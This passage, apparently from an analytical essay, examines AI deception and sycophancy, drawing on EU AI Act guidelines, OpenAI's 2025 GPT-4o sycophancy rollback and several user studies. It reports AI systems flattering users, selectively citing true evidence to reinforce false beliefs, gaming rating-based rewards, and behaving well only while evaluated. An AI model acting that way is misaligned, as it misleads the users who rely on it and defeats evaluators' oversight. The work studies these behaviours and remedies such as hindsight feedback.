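The law doesn't require the system or its maker to gain from the deception, or anyone to intend it. The Commission notes that a system may learn deceptive techniques because they improve its performance at its task. Our chatbot's invented dates could be an example. But the Commission also says that a system which "incidentally" produces false information may not count as using deceptive techniques, particularly if the provider has warned users and added safeguards, and the system isn't meant for sensitive uses such as health care. So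 the guidelines also distinguish deception from error, but the distinction depends partly on the provider's precautions.

The third condition depends partly on what the person would otherwise have decided. If an AI sales agent lies to Luca about the garden but he would have viewed the house anyway, the condition isn't met, and his regret in payoff is likewise zero.

Unlike the harm in Skyrms's clause, the harm in the fourth condition can fall on someone other than the person deceived. One of the Commission's examples is a system that detects when it is being evaluated, behaves well until the evaluation ends and then resumes its bad behavior. The evaluator may lose nothing, while people who later rely on the system are harmed. A clause that covered only the receiver's own losses could miss this case.

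The Commission explains that courts and regulators should interpret the Article 5 bans narrowly because violations interfere the most with other people's freedoms and carry the highest fines, up to €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover. That is a good reason to require significant harm for a ban, but not to require any harm in a definition of deception. The guidelines themselves describe deceptive techniques without mentioning harm and add it as a separate condition. *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, by the law firm Arthur Cox, includes systems that use subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking among those unlikely to cause significant harm. Such techniques are still subliminal, and a chatbot's white lie can likewise be deceptive without being banned.

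## Sycophantic AI answers: what users approve and what serves them

A chatbot's white lies are often praise. A user who asks about her poem or her quarrel with a friend may get a more flattering answer than the facts support. Researchers call this tendency *sycophancy*. Users often like such answers, so whether flattery harms a user depends on how we measure her payoff.

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot for its opinion of her business plan. The plan is weak, and the business will fail if she launches it. If the chatbot praises the plan, she launches and loses 20. If it criticizes the plan honestly, she gives up and loses only the 2 she has already spent. If it gives no answer, she launches anyway and loses 20. She rates the answer out of ten as soon as she gets it.

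| Chatbot's answer | Her rating | Her outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Praise | 9 | −20 |
| Honest criticism | 5 | −2 |
| None | 0 | −20 |

If her payoff is her rating, praise leaves her 4 better off than honesty and 9 better off than silence. She learns everything she needs to know from the criticism, so the full-knowledge baseline gives the same result as the honest-signal one. Measured by ratings, praise therefore harms nobody on any baseline. If her payoff is her outcome, praise leaves her 18 worse off than honesty and no worse off than silence.

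Ratings are an especially poor choice for the user's payoff because developers also use them to train chatbots. Suppose the chatbot's reward is her rating. If her payoff is also her rating, the two always gain or lose together, like the fishermen who share their catch, so no answer could meet both of Skyrms's payoff clauses, whatever it led her to believe. If her payoff is her outcome, the chatbot gains 4 by praising the plan instead of criticizing it, and she loses 18.

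The praise can also mislead her without changing what she does. Suppose she at first gave the plan a 0.5 chance of success and thought success would bring her 50. Launching then had an expected payoff of 15, so she was already going to launch. Praise raises her estimate of the chance of success to 0.8, which is further from the truth, but she still launches.

### An update that users liked

OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT, on Friday, April 25, 2025. By Sunday night the company was changing the model's standing instructions to make it less sycophantic, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), besides flattering people, the update validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

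OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. The company did not say how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal contributed to the problem.

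Before the launch, OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off. None of the company's launch checks tested for sycophancy. It launched the update based on the users' response, a decision it later called "the wrong call."

The episode shows that users can approve of a model that its developer, on reflection, thinks is bad for them. It is weaker evidence that the model was bad for them, because OpenAI's account doesn't compare how people fared after taking advice from the two versions. User feedback was also one of the signals OpenAI was watching when it changed its mind. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. But long-term satisfaction is still a form of approval, and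 a user can be satisfied for a long time with advice that has harmed her.

### Advice about quarrels

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured what users thought of flattering advice and how it affected what they intended to do. They first found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did. One set of questions came from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. In 2,000 cases where the forum had decided they were, the models sided with them 51 percent of the time on average.

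In two of the three experiments that followed, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of these conflicts and read a reply that either affirmed or criticized what they had done. In the third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table shows how much the affirming version, compared with the critical one, changed their average answers on seven-point scales.

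| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with a warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, with the reply attributed to a person or an AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants nevertheless preferred the affirming replies. In the live chat, they rated these replies about half a point higher in quality, trusted the model more, and were about 0.6 points more willing to use it again. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75 percent of those who had read criticism apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had read affirmation.

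These results fit the pattern in the business-plan example, but they don't show how large the harm was, or whether the live-chat participants were harmed at all. In a preprint with the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain that they instructed one version of the chatbot to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and unjustified. The critical version therefore wasn't an honest adviser, and nobody established who had been at fault. A participant who had behaved well got bad advice from it, and her greater willingness to repair the relationship may not have served her if she then apologized for something she hadn't done wrong. The imagined conflicts are better in this respect because the forum had at least reached a verdict on each.

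The experiments also had no neutral condition, partly because readers often took neutral replies as support. Cheng and colleagues suggest that uncritical affirmation may leave people worse off than if they had never asked for advice. Their data can't test this because the experiments compared affirmation only with criticism. Someone who was already sure she was right might have refused to apologize even without asking for advice, just as the woman with the business plan would have launched anyway.

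Some of the harm may fall on people other than the user. If two friends fall out and one never apologizes because a chatbot told her she was right, the other friend is harmed too.

People give similar ratings outside experiments. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analyzed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, a chatbot made by Anthropic, where two of the four researchers work. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, or lead her to judgments or actions that didn't reflect her values. Fewer than one in a thousand had severe potential to distort beliefs. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for any of these problems got a thumbs-up more often than average.

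Some users regretted sending personal messages that Claude had drafted for them, and afterwards said things like "it wasn't me". They may not be the same users who clicked the thumbs-up button, so the two findings don't show that people regret the conversations they approve of. Sharma and colleagues also acknowledge that the high ratings might reflect a lasting wish to defer to someone else's judgment, in which case the ratings would be less misleading than they look.

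### Ratings given in hindsight

Users who rate an answer right after a conversation are partly predicting how it will turn out for them. Once the woman has heard that her plan is excellent, she thinks launching it is worth 0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 20 = 36. After honest criticism, she expects to lose 2. If she rates the two answers by what she expects from them, she will rate the praise higher, although it will leave her with −20. The chatbot can therefore get a higher rating by making her more optimistic, without helping her.

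Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, propose removing this incentive by asking for ratings only after the evaluator has seen the outcome. To express the difference in the notation used for the games, let a be what the user does after the answer, p(s) the probability she then gives to state s, and q(s) the probability of s according to a source that the answer can't influence.

- foresight value = Σ p(s) × Receiver(a, s)
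- hindsight value = Σ q(s) × Receiver(a, s)

The answer affects a in both formulas, as it should, because good advice works by changing what people do. But in the first formula, the answer also affects the probabilities used to judge the result.

The independent source doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose it puts the plan's chance of failure at 90 percent, when failure is in fact certain. Launching is then worth 0.1 × 50 − 0.9 × 20 = −13, so criticism still scores higher, at −2. This holds as long as the source puts the chance of failure above about 74 percent. Even when the source is wrong, the chatbot can't improve its score by misleading the user about her prospects.

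Liang and colleagues simulate outcomes, because waiting for real ones would be slow and exposing people to bad advice for the sake of training would be hard to justify. In their main setting, a chatbot helps a customer choose between three products whose features she can't see. A second, larger language model plays the customer, decides what to buy and generates the result. It then compares the chatbot's answers, either right after the conversation or once it knows whether the product was suitable. Training on the immediate judgments steadily raised the customer's satisfaction while the true value of her purchases fell.

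They then tested two trained chatbots on 200 people. Each participant had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and could ask the chatbot about features and prices before deciding whether to buy. *True utility* was 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying something that didn't meet the requirement. For a suitable product, it was the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid. Buyers counted as regretting their decision if they chose to return the product.

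| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating right after the chat (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating once the outcome was known | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Users' immediate ratings were nearly the same for a chatbot that served them and one that didn't. For the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, these ratings had no significant correlation with true utility. Later ratings and returns both clearly favored the other chatbot.

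This study is the best evidence here that users can approve of answers that don't serve them, because it measured both approval and interest for the same people. The case was an easy one, since the experimenters assigned the requirements and nobody could dispute what the customer needed. The worse chatbot's main fault was making false claims about products, which isn't quite the same as flattering the customer. On a separate test of sycophancy, where lower scores are better, the original model scored 0.685, the model trained on immediate feedback scored 0.700, and the model trained on hindsight scored 0.667, so the effect on agreeableness itself was small.

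### Misleading a careful user with true statements

Two studies from 2026 use probability theory to examine how far a user can protect herself by reasoning carefully about what the chatbot tells her.

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, consider a user who tells a chatbot her hypothesis and gets an example. A sycophantic chatbot picks an example that fits her hypothesis, whereas an unbiased one would choose without regard to it. She updates her probabilities correctly, except that she assumes the example is unbiased.

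Suppose a user sees the numbers 2, 4 and 6, which follow a hidden rule that all three must be even. She thinks this rule and a narrower one, even numbers increasing by two, are equally likely. She mentions the narrower rule, and the chatbot offers 8, 10 and 12, which also follows the real rule. But if a hundred times as many sequences fit the real rule as fit the narrower one, a random draw is a hundred times as likely to produce this sequence under the narrower rule. If she treats the sequence as a random draw, her probability for the real rule falls from 1/2 to about 1/100.

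Batista and Griffiths prove that if users' hypotheses are distributed according to their initial probabilities, the sycophantic chatbot leaves those probabilities unchanged on average. Write h for a hypothesis, d₀ for what users knew at first and d₁ for the chatbot's example. Then:

Average of P(h | d₀, d₁) = P(h | d₀)

For example, suppose the evidence supports a false rule with probability 0.7 and the true one with probability 0.3. If a hundred users each settle on a rule with those probabilities and then keep receiving examples that fit it, about 70 end up nearly certain of the false rule and 30 of the true one, so every user becomes more confident but the group as a whole gets no closer to the truth.

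In the test, 557 people saw the sequence 2, 4, 6 and then two more sequences from a chatbot based on GPT-5.1. The table shows how many had found the real rule by the end.

| How the chatbot chose its sequences | Participants who found the rule |
|---|---|
| At random from sequences of even numbers | 29.5% |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% |
| Its own choice, with instructions to be enthusiastic and agreeable | 11.8% |
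| To confirm the participant's guess | 8.4% |
| Its own choice, with no instructions about sequences or tone | 5.9% |

Participants did about as badly with the ordinary chatbot as with the one told to confirm every guess, and the two had similar effects on their confidence. They did significantly worse with the ordinary chatbot than with random examples, though the difference between confirming and contradicting examples was not significant. Calling the ordinary chatbot a flatterer seems odd, since it hadn't been told to praise anybody and participants did no worse with the openly enthusiastic version. The choice of examples seems to have held participants back, and a participant rating the conversation would have had no way to notice this.

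*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulates a user who is undecided between a true claim and a false one. In each of 100 rounds, she states an opinion and the chatbot reports one piece of evidence. With probability π, it reports whatever best supports what she just said. Otherwise it picks one of two true pieces of evidence at random. The paper simulates both a user who doesn't suspect the chatbot of favoring her opinion and one who does. The researchers ran 10,000 conversations for each value of π and counted how often the user became at least 99 percent sure of the false claim.

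False certainty almost never arose with an impartial chatbot. It arose in half of the conversations when the chatbot was always sycophantic, could invent evidence and had an unsuspecting user. Restricting the chatbot to true evidence made false certainty less common but did not prevent it, because the chatbot could still choose which truths to report. Warning the user also helped. She then tried to work out how sycophantic the chatbot was, and when it was highly sycophantic (high π), she noticed and stopped relying on it. At moderate values of π, she was still misled more often than by an impartial chatbot. Warned users found selective reporting of true evidence harder to detect than invented evidence.

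However, the warned user has some protection that the unsuspecting user lacks. If she starts undecided and understands exactly how the chatbot might behave, she will become 99 percent sure of the false claim in at most one conversation in 99, averaged over the values of π she thought possible. Like the meerkat that allows for false alarms, on average she also can't do worse than if the chatbot had said nothing. She is worse off only compared with a user of an impartial chatbot.

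Real users are probably somewhere in between. Chandra and colleagues mention two men who came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them but still became more delusional. Even a small risk matters for a product with a billion users, because harm to one in a thousand would affect a million people.

### When flattery deceives nobody

Some flattery carries no information, true or false. If a chatbot opens every reply with "Great question!", its users soon learn to infer nothing about their questions from it. The same could happen with praise for business plans. If the woman knows that the chatbot praises every plan, she still thinks success and failure equally likely after hearing that hers is excellent. She launches and loses 20, which is 18 worse than with honest criticism. The praise hasn't misled her, but the chatbot has failed to give her useful information, as a female does in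 the mating game when she uses the same signal as everyone else.

So to count as deceptive, flattery must make the user's beliefs less accurate as well as leave her worse off than honesty would. To test whether the chatbot gains from making her beliefs less accurate, we could ask how she would rate the praise if she already knew the plan was weak. If she would still give it a 9, she enjoys being praised, and the chatbot doesn't need to mislead her to get its reward. If she would give it a 3, 6 points of its reward depend on her believing the praise.

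Cheng and colleagues' participants seem to have believed what they read. They described the affirming chatbot as objective or fair about as often as the critical one. Telling them that an AI had written the reply reduced their trust in it but not its influence on their judgment. A warm and friendly tone made no significant difference to whether they thought they were right or wanted to make amends. This suggests that a chatbot can be pleasant without doing the harm caused by endorsing what the user did.

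A user may also ask for encouragement and know what she is getting. Suppose the woman has signed a lease she can't cancel, opens tomorrow and asks for a pep talk. Honest criticism wouldn't save her any money now, and might make her first day worse. Levine's participants accepted deception when the truth would do unnecessary harm, so by their standard cheerful exaggeration would probably be fine. Some users take this view of sycophancy in general. Chandra and colleagues quote one who said the chatbot was "manipulating you, just not in a bad way".

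But agreeing to encouragement is different from agreeing to a false forecast. The chatbot can remind her how hard she has worked and help her plan the opening without telling her that the business is sure to succeed. If she relies on that forecast to borrow more money, we can't say she agreed to the loss, because she didn't know how risky the business was.

### Who decides what serves the user

If approval isn't a reliable guide to a user's interests, someone, often the developer, has to find another. That looks like the paternalism we worried about in the doctor who lies to her patient. We already made a judgment of this kind when we put the woman's loss at 18 in the business-plan example, because we counted only money. Suppose having tried to run her own business is worth 30 to her, even if it fails. Launching then gives her 10, compared with −2 for giving up. She would launch even after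 the criticism, so the praise doesn't make her worse off.

OpenAI acknowledged a version of this problem in its first statement about GPT-4o, saying that no single default could suit ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users. It planned to let people choose between several personalities. Sharma and colleagues go further and warn that an AI system that substitutes its own values for the user's may disempower the user, even if it is well intentioned.

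This objection is stronger against some remedies than others. A chatbot that refused to help with the plan, or exaggerated its faults to scare her off, would be deciding for her. A chatbot that criticizes the plan honestly can tell her that the business will probably fail and still leave her to decide whether trying is worth the money. Flattery can be the more paternalistic choice, if the chatbot has learned to spare people's feelings whether or not they want this.

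Honesty doesn't fully avoid the problem, since somebody still has to decide which truths are worth mentioning. A user who asks for help with the spelling in her business plan may not want an opinion on the business. Letting her choose the AI's personality in advance partly solves this, but her choice may be a general rule that doesn't fit this case, as with the patient who said he always wanted the truth.

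### Evidence that could separate approval from interest

Sycophancy tests that examine only the model can catch it giving up the truth to agree with a user, but they don't measure whether users liked the answer or what happened to those who relied on it. Batista and Griffiths cite a study by Fanous and colleagues that found sycophantic behavior in 58.2 percent of cases on mathematical and medical questions. In 14.7 percent, the model abandoned a correct answer for an incorrect one after the user disagreed. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it was adding such tests to its launch process.

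A better study would randomly give users praise, honest criticism as an honest-signal baseline, or no answer as a no-signal baseline. It would ask for one rating immediately and another when the outcome was known, and record the outcome separately. Before the second rating, participants could also see the answer they didn't get. Cheng and colleagues came close to this when they told their live-chat participants at the end that the experimenters had assigned the chatbot's stance. Asking for another rating at that point would have shown how much of the approval depended on believing that the verdict was sincere.

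Later regret alone can mislead. A person whose business fails may blame her landlord and remain grateful to the chatbot that encouraged her, and she can't regret missing advice she never knew she could have had. Users may also regret good advice that turned out badly through bad luck. Comparing average results across randomly assigned groups deals with both problems, because it doesn't depend on each user working out what went wrong.

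Missed opportunities are harder to see in hindsight. Suppose the woman's plan had been good and the chatbot had wrongly criticized it. She would have given up, lost 2 and never found out that she could have made 50. In Liang and colleagues' experiment, people who bought nothing also got no further information before giving their second rating. A chatbot trained on such ratings could learn to be too discouraging, because users see when its praise led to a failure but not when its criticism prevented a success. Simulating what would have happened if she had launched could correct this, if the simulation was reasonably accurate.

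A chatbot could influence even a rating given after the outcome, by telling the user that her failure was brave. The rating is more informative if she gives it after seeing both answers and both results, without further help from the chatbot. If she still preferred the praise, that would be good evidence that the encouragement was worth more to her than the money she lost.
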